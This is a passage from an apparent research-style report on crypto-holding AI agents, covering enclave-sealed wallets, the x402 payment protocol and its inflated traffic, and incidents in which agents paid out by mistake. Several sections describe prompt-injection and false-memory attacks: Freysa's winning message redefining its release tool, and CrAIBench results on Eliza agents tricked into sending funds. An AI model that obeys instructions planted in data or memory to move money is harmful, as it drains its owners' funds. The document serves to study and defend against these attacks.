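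A developer can use such an enclave to show strangers that only the agent's program can spend from its address:

1. The program starts inside the enclave and generates a private key and its address there.
2. The processor computes a hash of the software it has loaded. Changing a single character of the software would produce a different hash.
3. The program gives the processor a short message to go with the hash, such as the agent's address.
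4. The processor signs the hash and the message together. Anyone can use Intel's public key to check that a genuine Intel processor made the signature. Engineers call this signed statement a remote attestation.
5. An outsider downloads the developer's published code, computes its hash and compares it with the one in the statement.
6. The outsider reads the code to make sure that it never sends the key anywhere.

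The last step is easy to skip, but the proof means little without it, because a program that emailed its key to the developer would get an equally valid statement. Even code that keeps the key secret can make bad payments. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can formally check a simple rule-based bot against its specification, but that current proof systems can't do this for a language model with 13 billion parameters. A stranger can therefore try prompt injection on a sealed agent just as on any other.

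Comparing the hashes was also difficult. Phala's *truth of AI Agent*, an account by the company that developed the enclave software, acknowledges that outsiders could not yet rebuild the operating system exactly from its source, so they had to download and inspect a finished copy. The developers could not publish the agent's start-up file because it contained access keys for outside services. Phala instead offered a zero-knowledge proof, which showed, without revealing the file, that it matched the hash in the processor's statement and named the published program. The file's other settings stayed hidden, and a careful outsider had to work out from the public code what those settings could change.

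### The tee_hee_he experiment

*setting your pet rock free*, the builders' announcement from Nous Research, cites Truth Terminal as an example of the problem they wanted to solve. Truth Terminal's followers had to trust Andy Ayrey, who held the passwords and keys, to relay the model's words faithfully. A promise not to use the passwords wouldn't help, because people who have seen a password can't prove that they have forgotten it. The builders called this the "mechanical turk problem", after the eighteenth-century chess machine with a man hidden inside. An attestation can also show whether a person is choosing among the model's drafts, as Ayrey did, because the published code determines what gets posted.

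Sealing the wallet was easy because the program only had to create the key inside the enclave and keep it there. The X account took more work. The developers gave the enclave the login for an email account at Cock.li, a provider that allows accounts with no recovery option. The program checked that the email account had no recovery option and replaced its password with one it had generated. It then logged in to X through a browser running inside the enclave, changed the X password, and linked the X account to the sealed email address. It also removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions that would have let a person back in.

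Immediately after resetting the password, the program requested an attestation that included the name of the X account. An attestation with that name therefore showed that the takeover was complete. The agent was set to post every 30 minutes.

After seven days, the program would print the account's credentials to a log that the developers could read, so they could reclaim the account or hand it to another agent. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) therefore describes the guarantee as lasting only for the run. The announcement doesn't mention releasing the Ethereum key. If the key existed only on that machine, any ether left in the wallet would have become unspendable once the machine shut down for good.

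Neither Nous Research nor Phala gives a balance for the wallet. The large sums were in a memecoin called TEE, which a stranger created on Ethereum 34 minutes after the builders announced the agent. ChainCatcher's *The counterattack of ETH AI Meme* puts its value at $40 million within six hours. Phala puts it at $45 million later that night, probably at midnight, although its timeline says noon, when the token did not yet exist. The builders had said that the agent had no connection with any token.

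Phala argues that the attestation makes this easy to verify. Outsiders can use it to check that the agent's program contained no code for creating a token, but they can't use it to check whether the developers created TEE on other computers with other wallets. There is no evidence that they did.

### Spore.fun: agents that had to pay rent

Marvin Tong, Phala's founder, announced Spore.fun on 24 December 2024. Tong argued in *A self-replicating AI, will Spore.fun be the next Alpha?* (2024) that AI designed by people would share their limits, so agents should create other agents and let natural selection improve them. He hoped this would bring artificial general intelligence sooner. The project's "Ten Commandments", reprinted in part by the crypto writer 0xjs, required each AI to earn its own wealth and destroy itself if it failed. Tong told readers not to invest lightly. Phala also supplied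 the servers that the agents would rent, so more agents would have meant more customers for the company.

Each agent ran on the Eliza software and had a file of traits, such as how often it posted. It would create a token on pump.fun, advertise it on X and pay for its server from its own funds. If the token's market capitalisation reached $500,000, the program would create a wallet and a token for a child and copy the parent's traits with random changes. An agent that did not reach the target within a set period, for example 14 days, would shut down. *Spore in the Wild*, the main study of the project, says the agent's remaining money would go to a common treasury. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) says the money would return to the parent, and that holders of the parent's tokens voted on the child's characteristics.

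Market capitalisation is a poor test of whether an agent can support itself. Suppose an agent's token has a supply of one billion, and a liquidity pool holds 200 million of the tokens and $50,000. The market capitalisation is $250,000. Under the constant-product rule, ignoring fees, one buyer can double it to $500,000 by spending about $20,700. The agent can then reproduce, although it has earned nothing from the purchase unless it sold some of its own tokens. The buyer can sell once the child has launched.

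Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, followed the project for four months. They collected 17,232 posts that the original agent made on X between January and April 2025, nearly all of them replies to other accounts. They also traced token launches, prices and payments on Solana, and interviewed two of the core developers for an hour each. The original agent had two children, Adam and Eve. The next three generations had six, four and one, for a total of 14 agents including the original. Hu and Rong cite a fan-edited wiki for these counts.

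By 18 May 2025, less than five months after the launch, only the original agent was still running. Its token had a market capitalisation of $1.1 million and its wallet held $114,072.45. That balance would cover a server bill of $1,000 a month for nine and a half years if it were in dollars or SOL, but selling it might bring in far less if most of it were in the agent's own token. Hu and Rong report that the agents funded themselves as designed, but they give no income or server costs for any agent, so readers can't tell whether the survivor was making a profit or spending an early windfall. They describe no formal end to the experiment, but births stopped after the fifth generation, which they attribute to external pressures.

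Sniper bots were one such pressure. These trading programs watched the public wallets that paid for new launches and bought a child's cheapest tokens in the same batch of transactions as the launch, which left little for ordinary buyers. Hu and Rong write that this wiped out the first generation, by which they probably mean the first attempts to launch children, since the original agent survived.

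The developers hurriedly wrote a patch that spread the money across seven launches and kept the token with the fewest snipers. Ordinary users complained, presumably because some had bought tokens that the agent then abandoned. Another patch had the agent launch tokens one at a time, drop any with suspicious early buying and publish a token's address only when demand for it looked natural. Phala nevertheless advertised the agents as evolving without human intervention.

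Hu and Rong see more independence in Adam and Eve, which started with identical code. When a developer proposed letting the public contribute traits to their offspring, Adam posted that it wanted no human involvement, while Eve welcomed the idea. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the agents' experiences on X. The evidence is thin, since a language model can give different answers to the same question by chance. Tong, rather than the agents, also turned the two replies into separate rules for their descendants. Adam's would launch without protection from snipers, and Eve's would accept public proposals and set aside part of their funds for running costs.

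Agents still have difficulty earning money. *OpenLife* (2026), a later experiment with language model agents on the open internet, found that they rarely started activities on their own. It attributes this partly to software that was not yet adequate for sustained work and partly to the outside world, which gave them almost no way to earn money.

### What stayed outside the enclave

| Outside the enclave | tee_hee_he | Spore.fun |
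|---|---|---|
| Hosting | One machine, which the developers could switch off | Servers from Phala, whose founder ran the experiment |
| Language model | Reached through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to model providers | Ran in Phala's enclaves, according to Hu and Rong |
| Changes to the code | None during the week | Developers wrote patches between generations and had a kill switch |
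| Social media account | X could suspend it | X could suspend it |
| Trust in the processor | Intel | The maker of the processors in Phala's servers |

The most serious gap in tee_hee_he's security was its reliance on an outside model provider. Nous Research acknowledged that the experiment depended on OpenRouter to run the model faithfully. If an agent makes payments based on its model's replies, someone who controls those replies can direct a payment to their own address. The enclave would sign it, and the attestation would still be valid because the code had run exactly as published. The builders could have avoided this by running the model inside an enclave too, but a large model would have needed much more powerful hardware.

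X's rules also constrained the agents. Hu and Rong note that X limited accounts to 2,400 posts a day and required a verified phone number from users of its developer interface. The phone requirement was awkward for an agent like tee_hee_he, whose program had deliberately removed any phone number. The email provider was another weak point, since it could in principle read a password-reset message.

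The proof also depends on Intel, which could vouch for a processor that leaks secret data. Researchers have documented weaknesses in enclaves, including some that people with physical access to the machine can exploit. Both a hosting company and an operator who keeps the machine at home have that access.

According to *Conversable Complexity* (2026), Hu and Rong later argued in their work on "sovereign agents" that an agent's autonomy depends on infrastructure as well as on the model's abilities. The two experiments support this. For a week, tee_hee_he's builders probably could not spend its ether, a claim no one could make about Truth Terminal's. The case for Spore.fun's autonomy is weaker because its developers kept changing the program that controlled the keys.

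### Repairing a sealed agent

A sealed key makes mistakes harder to fix. A corrected program has a different hash, so the system needs a rule for whether that program may use the old key. If the developers can approve it, they can also approve a version that sends them all the money, so they can't fully prove that they are unable to take the agent's money. If nobody can approve it, a program that overpays will keep overpaying until the wallet is empty or someone stops the machine.

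The seven-day limit on tee_hee_he was a compromise, since it gave the builders a date when they could step in. They could have cut the power sooner, but while that would have stopped further payments, it would not have recovered money already sent and might have trapped the rest. Spore.fun's kill switch had the same limitation unless the program first moved the agent's funds elsewhere.

Marino and Juels describe a worse case, in which an agent told to increase its holdings starts a pyramid scheme. If it uses a pseudonym and runs on a decentralised network, its victims may have no way to identify it or shut it down. Neither experiment posed this problem, because people knew who had built the agents and could turn them off. Allen and colleagues list unstoppable agents among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency, but say researchers still need to establish which of these dangers are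 realistic.

### Enclave agents since 2024

Other developers soon made the technique easier to copy. Artela, a blockchain company, credits Phala and Nous Research with packaging Eliza to run in an enclave. In this version, the software derives the agent's private key from the enclave system's root key, so a developer never has to handle the private key. This can also let an agent recover its key after a restart. But the rules for using the root key become critical, since a program that could impersonate the agent would get the same private key.

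In 2025, a partnership between ElizaOS and the blockchain network Oasis let developers run Eliza agents on a network of enclaves, according to Marino and Juels. Using a network avoids the dependence on a single machine that tee_hee_he had, but it also removes the easiest way to stop a faulty agent. Oasis' *The Agentic Web* gives much the same reason for using enclaves as Nous Research did, which is that an agent on an ordinary server leaves its users at its creator's mercy.

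Developers have also worked on the hardware's weaknesses. The programme for Flashbots' *TEE.salon @ Buenos Aires 6th Edition* (November 2025) included "Proof of Cloud", a register of machines meant to protect against physical attacks. The register would let a user check where an enclave is running as well as what it runs. This could rule out a machine in the operator's home, but the user would have to trust the data centre and whoever keeps the register.

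Standards are less advanced. Xia and colleagues describe one proposal, ERC-7913, that would let smart contracts check signatures from a wider range of keys, including keys generated in enclaves. Another, ERC-7857, represents an agent as an NFT whose model data can be encrypted with the help of an enclave. Only 2 of the 13 Ethereum standards that Xia and colleagues classed as specific to AI had reached final status, although developers often use standards that are still drafts. Enclaves are already common on Ethereum for assembling blocks, the batches in which the network records transactions. In August 2026, Allen and colleagues reported that specialist companies and other builders used trusted computing to assemble nearly half of Ethereum's blocks.

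## x402: a protocol for programs to pay each other

An agent with a wallet still needs sellers that will take its money, and most online services ask new customers to open an account and register a card. In May 2025 Coinbase introduced x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a single web request with a stablecoin and without an account. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported that one public dashboard attributed about 130 million payments to x402 a year later. When researchers traced the payments on the Base blockchain, they found that most had gone from a wallet to itself or to another wallet in the same linked group, though some people in the industry read such numbers as proof that agents already had an economy of their own.

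The name x402 comes from code 402, "Payment Required", one of the standard replies a web server can send, like 404 for a page that doesn't exist. The web's designers set code 402 aside decades ago, but hardly anyone used it until Coinbase adopted it.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose an agent needs a weather forecast that a data service sells for one cent. The agent's wallet holds USDC on Base but no ether.

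1. The agent's program requests the forecast from the seller's server, much as a browser requests a page.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price and the blockchain address to pay.
3. The wallet signs an authorisation that states the amount, the seller's address, an expiry time and a one-time number. The program repeats its request with the signature attached.
4. The server passes the signature to a facilitator, a service that handles the blockchain side of the payment. The facilitator checks that the signature is valid and that the wallet holds at least one cent.
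5. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the USDC contract and pays the network fee in ether. The contract moves the cent and marks the one-time number as used, so nobody can collect the payment twice.
6. The server sends the forecast. Some sellers start work on the order, or even deliver it, before step 5 is complete.

The signature in step 3 follows an Ethereum standard called EIP-3009. The payer only signs a message, and someone else can put it into a transaction and pay the fee, so an agent needs only USDC to buy things. The facilitator can't raise the price or redirect the money, because the signature would no longer match, but it can refuse to submit the payment.

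The blockchain records the payer's address, the seller's address, the amount and the facilitator that submitted the transaction. It doesn't record the request, the 402 reply or the forecast, which are sent over ordinary internet connections. The record would be the same whether a language model, a ten-line script or a person clicking a button made the payment. It also doesn't show whether the payer and the seller are the same person.

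### Weak points in the purchase

Ling, Chen and colleagues tested the protocol, its official software and a live payment service for security flaws. Most of the flaws they found would hurt the seller, and in the worst cases the attacker got everything without proper payment. The signed authorisation names the seller and the amount but not the item, so the seller's software has to match each payment to the right order. The check in step 4 is also separate from the transfer in step 5, so a seller that delivers between them may never receive the money.

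Sellers can prevent much of this by using stricter checks and waiting for the transfer before starting expensive work, though waiting slows the service. The researchers reported the flaws to the companies concerned.

Language models raise a separate pricing problem. Many models reason at length before they answer, and the seller pays for that computing time even though the buyer sees only the answer. Ling and colleagues prove that a price based on the visible answer alone can't both be fair to ordinary buyers and protect the seller from a buyer who deliberately triggers long hidden reasoning.

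Buyers also take a risk, because the agent in the purchase above has no automatic way to get its cent back if the forecast is wrong or never arrives. Virtuals' marketplace, by contrast, holds a customer's money in escrow until someone approves the work.

### From Coinbase to a foundation

In September 2025 Coinbase announced an x402 Foundation with Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. An analyst quoted in Covering Companies' *Coinbase and Cloudflare Launch x402 Foundation to Develop AI Payment Ecosystem* (2025) saw the project as part of Coinbase's effort to depend less on trading. On 2 April 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that looks after shared software projects, announced that it would host the x402 Foundation and that Coinbase was contributing the protocol. It listed 22 supporters, including Google, Microsoft, Visa, Mastercard and American Express.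 In July the Linux Foundation (2026) reported that the x402 Foundation was operating with 40 members, which did not include Microsoft.

The foundation maintains the rules, while companies still process the payments. Anyone can run a facilitator, but by mid-May 2026 three of them, led by Coinbase's, had handled 71% of x402 payments across all blockchains. Nearly all the money was in USDC, which Circle can freeze.

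According to Shen and colleagues, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses digital mandates that other parties can verify to limit what an agent may spend on a user's behalf. An x402 seller accepts any valid signature from a funded wallet, so the limits have to come from the wallet's own spending rules. Google has built x402 into AP2, so a single purchase can use AP2 for permission and x402 for payment.

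Bloomberg's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026) called x402 one of at least two standards competing to carry payments between machines. Stripe helped set up the x402 Foundation and also developed a competing standard, the Machine Payments Protocol, with Tempo Labs.

The card networks also have schemes for agents, including Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines. Cardholders can usually dispute a payment, but Assodigitale's *Nasce la x402 Foundation*, an Italian trade article, argues that no card network can make a profit on charges of around 32 cents. For now, x402's clearest advantage is therefore in very cheap purchases from sellers the buyer has never dealt with. The difference may narrow, because the x402 Foundation plans to support cards as well as stablecoins.

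### 136.7 million payments on Base

In a second paper, *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined x402 payments on Base over 280 days, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. They counted a USDC transfer only if it used an EIP-3009 authorisation and one of 30 known facilitators had submitted it. Without the facilitator condition, the total would have been $772 million, because other applications also use EIP-3009.

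The researchers counted 136,708,672 payments that met both conditions, worth $44,121,384 in total. The average was about $0.32, but few payments were close to it. Payments through the facilitator Heurist averaged 0.4 cents, while those through another, Meridian, averaged $26. On Solana, the researchers found up to 49.5 million more payments, worth $9.0 million, but that count is less exact because Solana transfers carry no EIP-3009 marker.

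Next, the researchers grouped paying addresses that had the same distinctive ending, which would hardly happen by chance, or that had received their first money from the same source, often in identical amounts. They counted a shared source only if it sent money almost exclusively to one set of payers and the recipient they paid. This rule kept them from treating all of an exchange's customers as one owner.

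They then sorted every payment into one of three classes:

| Class | What the ledger shows | Share of payments | Value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | An address paid itself, or the money stayed inside a completely closed group | 21.20% | $23.86 million | $0.82 |
| Internal | Payer and recipient belong to one linked group, but some money leaves the group | 63.78% | $7.42 million | $0.09 |
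| Unattributed | The researchers found no link between payer and recipient | 15.02% | $12.84 million | $0.63 |

Almost all of the fictitious payments came from three addresses, which paid themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025 and all stopped within the same two seconds. Most of the rest came from four groups whose members passed $779,489 among themselves and sent none of it outside. The remainder came from other addresses that paid themselves.

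The largest internal group is called lnpay, after the web address where it advertises. Its 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient, averaging 1.3 cents each. The recipient took in $415,765 and returned $408,848 of it, or 98.34%, to the address that had funded the wallets.

A legitimate business could leave a similar record. A custodial service might hold wallets for many customers' agents, fund them all from its own treasury and bill the customers by card. Ling and colleagues cite lnpay's product page to describe how such services work, and they make no claim about any operator's intentions or its business outside the blockchain. They argue that internal payments don't count as trade between independent parties, even if made on behalf of real customers, just as a payment company's bookkeeping entries don't count as sales.

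The grouping could be wrong in places, because some of the internal groups are based only on a shared source of money. If the members of those groups were all independent, the fictitious and internal classes together would still make up 72.38% of payments, down from 84.98%.

The unattributed payments are harder to classify. The researchers had seven people judge the behaviour of 500 payers and trained statistical models on their judgments. The models flagged 87.82% of the unattributed payers as behaving like manufactured traffic. This is weak evidence, because a genuine agent also pays automatically, at all hours and in small identical amounts, and the judges may have counted those traits as signs of manufactured traffic.

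### Between $187,861 and $20.26 million

Ling and colleagues estimate that independent trade on Base was worth between $187,861 and $20.26 million. The upper figure includes all payments they could not prove fictitious, $7.42 million of them internal and $12.84 million unattributed. The lower figure includes only unattributed payments to sellers listed in the Bazaar, Coinbase's catalogue of x402 services.

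The upper figure is 108 times the lower one because two questions can't be answered from the ledger. About $12.65 million of the unattributed money went to addresses outside the catalogue, which could be private services or ordinary wallets. The other $7.42 million belongs in the total only if the linked groups had real customers.

Even the lower figure may be too high, because a seller could pay its own listed service from a wallet with no visible connection to it, and the study would count the payment as independent. Taken at face value, $187,861 over 280 days is $671 a day for the whole catalogue. Listed sellers received $13.26 million in all, so only 1.4% of their takings came from payers outside a linked group.

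### Why the count is cheap to inflate

Because the facilitator usually pays the network fee, sending money in circles costs the sender almost nothing. Ling and colleagues estimate that fees for all the payments on Base totaled $355,583, or about $0.0026 for each of the 136,708,672 payments. A second estimate, based on fees sampled each month, gives $142,996, or about $0.0010 per payment.

If someone owns two wallets and passes one dollar back and forth between them a million times, the public record gains a million payments totaling $1 million. The owner still has the dollar, and the facilitator has spent about $2,600.

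Owners may have good reasons to do this. Public sites rank x402 services by their number of payments, and the promoters of some tokens point to x402 traffic as a reason to buy. The first big surge, in October 2025, came with the launch of a token called PING, which people created and bought through x402 payments. Real growth in trade would normally bring in new customers, but the number of paying addresses on Base fell as the number of payments rose:

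| Month | Paying addresses | Payments per address | Total payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 175,234 | 23 | About 4 million |
| November 2025 | 118,764 | 541 | 64.3 million |
| December 2025 | 46,791 | 920 | 43.0 million |
| January 2026 | 14,581 | 832 | About 12 million |

On 1 January 2026 Coinbase's facilitator, which had submitted most of the payments on Base, began charging for each one. Daily payments fell by about 684,000. The timing suggests that much of the traffic had depended on free processing, but several large groups were winding down in the same weeks, and the researchers could not separate the two effects.

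### What the sellers earned

The Bazaar is less busy than its number of listings suggests. In June 2026 it had 25,163 listings that accepted payment on Base, but they used only 811 different recipient addresses. Two of those addresses accounted for 77% of the listings and earned about $2,234 between them.

Of the 811 recipients, 624 had received at least one payment, 249 had earned at least $10 in total, and 97 had earned at least $100. Median earnings among the 624 were $3.96. These figures include all money that reached a seller's address, some of which came from outside x402 or from linked wallets. 234 sellers had earned at least $10 from x402 payments alone.

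Many of the services may also have closed. The researchers sent one request to each of the 910 web hosts in the catalogue, and only 474 returned a price. The number still operating is probably somewhat higher, because a single request can miss a service that is briefly offline or requires a different kind of request.

### Figures since June 2026

In the first half of 2026, Base carried about 145,500 x402 payments a day, compared with more than 2 million a day in November. The newest blockchain data, from Shen and colleagues, covers one x402 contract on Base until 1 September 2026. The contract had handled 432,913 payments worth $130,171, and monthly payments fell from 240,098 in March to 1,098 in August. Most facilitators don't use this contract, so its decline is weak evidence about x402 as a whole.

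Half of the contract's payments were for $0.0012 or less, which is below the main estimate of the network fee and barely above the lower one. Without a subsidy, a seller at that price would have to combine many purchases into one payment or lose nearly all of its income to fees. About 80% of the $130,171 passed through the contract on a single day in December, when someone repeatedly split $9,997 in half and sent the pieces from wallet to wallet. Shen and colleagues conclude that at least 42% of that day's total was the same money counted again.

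Assodigitale reported in July 2026 that x402's website advertised about 75 million payments worth $24 million in the previous 30 days. For the same period, the statistics site DefiLlama showed $572,000, though its label suggests that figure may measure something else. The website's payment count seems too high to be current, and the site may have been showing an old figure. The count exceeds the 64.3 million payments that Base carried in its busiest month, and adding Solana's entire 280-day count to a typical 2026 month on Base gives only 54 million.

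### Registering an agent's identity

A buyer that finds an unknown seller through a catalogue needs some way to judge it. ERC-8004, the standard for giving agents a public identity on a blockchain, tries to meet this need with three registries. The identity registry issues each agent an NFT that links to a file describing its services and records its payment address. The reputation registry stores scores from customers. The validation registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no working copy of it on the three networks it studied up to 13 May 2026.

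A registration proves that someone with a private key paid a small fee to create a record, but not that a language model is running or that two agents have different owners. The owner can also sell the NFT, so the agent's name and past scores can pass to a stranger.

Xiong and colleagues checked 173,473 agent registrations. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description and at least one live service, about 12,000 in all. More than half of the Ethereum registrations had no link to a description. Just 446 transactions created nearly half of them in batches.

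Shen and colleagues' wider count of registrations shows two ways to inflate the total. On BNB Smart Chain, 264,877 addresses registered an average of 1.2 agents each, which fits people using many wallets in the hope of free tokens. On Avalanche, a smaller network, 54 addresses registered an average of 33.5 agents each. A limit on registrations per address would prevent only the second kind of inflation.

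Customer scores are no more reliable. Xiong and colleagues put the typical cost of faking or damaging a reputation at 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base. They flagged 90.6% of reviewers on Base as part of coordinated groups. Removing those reviewers' scores would leave 86.8% of the rated agents there with no valid score. The standard lets a reviewer attach proof of an x402 payment, but few scores come with evidence of a real transaction. Such proof would help only if the payment came from an independent customer, which an x402 record can't show.

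### How much happens without a person

x402 does remove a real obstacle. A program can learn a price, pay it and receive the goods within seconds, and no person has to approve the purchase or hold an account with the seller. Someone still has to fund the wallet, though, and in the largest groups on Base that was an operator whose money mostly came back.

Ling and colleagues measured how much each frequent payer's activity varied over the day, on a scale where 0 means a constant rate around the clock. The typical score was 0.08 for fictitious payers and 0.12 for the linked groups, but 0.79 for customers of catalogue services outside those groups. The payments most likely to be real purchases followed a daily rhythm, which suggests that people started many of them, either directly or by giving an agent a task. An agent scheduled to run during office hours would produce the same pattern, so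 this doesn't rule out independent agents.

There is even less evidence of agents earning money. A seller's address doesn't show whether a language model or an ordinary company runs the service behind it, and most of the advertised sellers had earned less than $10.

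## Freysa, aixbt and Lobstar Wilde: agents that paid out by mistake

An agent that can pay strangers without a person's approval can pay the wrong person or the wrong amount. In November 2024 an agent called Freysa gave away a prize of about $47,000 that it had been instructed to guard. In March 2025 aixbt, the market commentator on Virtuals, lost about $100,000 in ether to an attacker. In February 2026 Lobstar Wilde meant to send a stranger a small tip but sent tokens with a paper value of about $440,000. The three losses had different causes, so a defence against one would often not have prevented another.

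### Freysa: a game of persuasion

Freysa's developers opened their game on 22 November 2024. Anyone could pay to send the agent a message, and the agent had one tool to release the prize money and another to refuse. Its instructions were to never release the money, whatever anyone wrote. The first message cost $10 and each later one cost 0.78% more than the one before, up to a cap of $4,500, according to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024). Players paid in ether on Base, and 70% of each fee went into the prize.

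Under this rule, the price of a message and the prize grew at nearly the same rate. Once fees made up most of the pool, the prize was roughly 90 times the price of the next message (0.7 / 0.0078). A player who thought a message had a better than 1 in 90 chance of working therefore had reason to send it, even when it cost hundreds of dollars. The last message cost $449.22, according to The Block's *Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans*, and won $47,316.05, or 105 times as much.

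By then 195 players had sent 482 messages. Some had posed as security auditors, and others had made emotional or philosophical appeals. The winning message redefined the release tool as the one for accepting incoming money, then offered a $100 donation, so the model called it.

In *0xfreysa/agent*, the programmer Simon Willison describes the game as a prompt injection challenge with a financial incentive. He notes that the agent's instructions and code were public, so players could look up which tools it had. That made the game easier than attacking a system with secret code and instructions, but many agents that hold money also run on public code, such as Eliza.

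Freysa refused 481 attempts before paying out on the 482nd. If each message had a 1 in 482 chance of working, there was a 63% chance that at least one of 482 would work. Blocking 99.8% of attempts is therefore not enough when people can keep trying. Players also won the next two games, collecting $12,920.08 and $20,843.04. The rules promised the money to whoever succeeded, so none of these wins was theft.

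### Prompt injection and false memories

Freysa's players wrote to the agent directly. An attacker can also plant instructions in material the agent fetches, such as a web page or a reply on X. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) adds a third route, the agent's memory. The paper represents the text a model receives as c = (p, d, k, h), where p is the user's request, d is data from outside, k is fixed knowledge and h is the history of earlier interactions. Ordinary prompt injection changes p or d, while a false-memory attack changes h and can take effect long after the attacker has left.

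The researchers first tried this on Eliza. They connected an agent to an X account and a wallet on an Ethereum test network, then replied to one of its posts with a request for money. The agent sent 0.001 ether. The same attack worked on the main Ethereum network with real funds. Eliza kept the private key away from the model, but this didn't prevent the attack, because the attacker only needed the agent to send a payment.

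Next they marked all text from X as data and told the model not to follow instructions in it. This stopped the attack unless the agent's owner had recently made a genuine payment through another channel. In that case no defence of this kind worked, because Eliza stores past transactions and shows them to the model again, which made a stranger's request look like another genuine payment.

An attacker can also plant false history in an agent's memory. One of the researchers sent an Eliza agent a Discord message that imitated the agent's own records and ended with a harmless question. The agent answered the question and stored the whole message. When a different user later asked on X for a transfer, the agent sent the test coins to the attacker's address. Eliza agents use one memory across all their platforms and users, so the attack didn't require the victim to see the planted message.

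To measure how often such attacks succeed, Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a set of simulated blockchain tasks such as placing a trade or voting in a DAO. Agents using four language models attempted 135 multi-step tasks, with 564 attacks. Each attack appeared once in data the agent fetched and once as a retrieved memory. An attack succeeded if the agent did what the attacker wanted.

The researchers also varied the agent's standing instructions. In one version they warned the model about harmful instructions, and in another they told it to get the user's confirmation before any financial transaction. The table gives the results for two of the models on the trading tasks, which account for 390 of the attacks.

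| Model | Standing instructions | Tasks completed with no attack | Planted data succeeded | False memory succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Default | 68 of 78 | 75% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | Warning | 71 of 78 | 22% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | Confirmation | 11 of 78 | 4% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Default | 74 of 78 | 0.8% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Warning | 73 of 78 | 0.3% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Confirmation | 61 of 78 | 0.2% | 36% |

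Across all tests of Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest model in the study, only about 1.4% of attacks using planted data succeeded, compared with 55.1% of those using false memories. Under the confirmation rule, GPT-4o also stopped doing most of its ordinary work, presumably because nobody was there to confirm anything, so the rule worked less well for that model than it appears.

The false-memory rates apply only once the attacker has planted the memory in the agent's records, which is a separate obstacle. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. But deception still works on some later systems. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) describes a reported loss of $150,000 to $200,000 in May 2026.

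Additional training was the most effective defence in the study. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, on 2,199 blockchain requests with false memories added and 3,000 ordinary tasks. Of 121 false-memory attacks, 103 succeeded before this training and two succeeded after it. The model also completed more of its users' tasks while under attack. But the tests covered only single-step tasks, and the attacks resembled those in the training data, whereas Freysa's players kept changing their approach until something worked.

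### aixbt: deceived model or stolen access?

Early on 18 March 2025 (UTC), an attacker obtained 55.5 ether from aixbt, worth about $106,200 according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*. The ether came from what the team called a simulation wallet, which held real money and which aixbt used to build model portfolios.

The agent's maintainer, who uses the name 0rxbt, said someone had broken into the dashboard the team used to run the agent. The intruder then queued two fraudulent prompts, and the agent made the payment. 0rxbt said the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation" and that other core systems were unaffected.

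The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) quotes this account but also suggests that the attacker coaxed the agent with a series of social media posts and perhaps injected commands into its systems. It notes that nobody had yet published a detailed technical breakdown. Marino and Juels later described the loss as a command injection attack but added no evidence.

The two versions of the incident agree that the attacker used written prompts but differ on how those prompts reached the model. The maintainer says they came through the operator's own channel. In that case, a model that obeys its operator would probably follow them, so teaching it to distrust strangers would have helped very little. If the attacker used public posts, anyone with an X account could have tried the same thing, and every agent that reads replies and holds money might be vulnerable.

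The team's response fits the maintainer's account better. The team paused the dashboard, changed servers and moved to new keys, none of which would make the model harder to trick. But the maintainer had a motive to deny that strangers could talk the agent out of its money, since traders were buying a token tied to the agent's reputation. The token fell by 21% that day. The AI Incident Database repeats the dashboard story with the word "allegedly" but doesn't independently confirm it. Stolen access is therefore the more likely explanation, though the evidence for it comes almost entirely from the people responsible for the dashboard.

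### Lobstar Wilde: a tip of 52 million tokens

Lobstar Wilde had no attacker, according to its maker, Nik Pash. Pash, an OpenAI employee, ran the agent on OpenClaw, a program for running personal AI agents. On 20 February 2026 he gave it a wallet with $50,000 in SOL and told it to turn this into $1 million. Strangers soon created a memecoin called LOBSTAR, sent the agent 5% of the supply and directed trading fees to its wallet. The agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR and sent it to people who begged on X.

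In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash (writing as pashpashpash) traced the mistake to a crash. OpenClaw keeps the current conversation in one record and longer-term notes in separate files. When a conversation grows too long, the software prompts the model to save important facts to the files before it condenses the rest. This conversation contained a tool name longer than the 200 characters that the model's provider allowed. The provider rejected every request, so the saving step never ran, and Pash had to start a new session.

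The agent still had its notes on its personality and tools, but it had never written down that it owned 5% of all LOBSTAR. Pash told it to read its old conversations. It picked up the habit of tipping from them but did not learn its balance.

On 22 February an X user called treasure David asked for 4 SOL, about $320, for his uncle's tetanus treatment. The agent bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR before checking its balance, which was 52 million tokens. It treated them all as the new purchase and sent them.

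ChainCatcher reports a rival explanation from users on X, that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but misplaced the decimal point by three digits and sent 52,439,283. The lost-balance explanation is more convincing because, by all accounts, the agent sent everything it had, and a decimal error would be very unlikely to produce exactly that number. At the price implied by the $441,788 paper value in Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026), 52,439 tokens would also have been worth $442, well above the 4 SOL requested.

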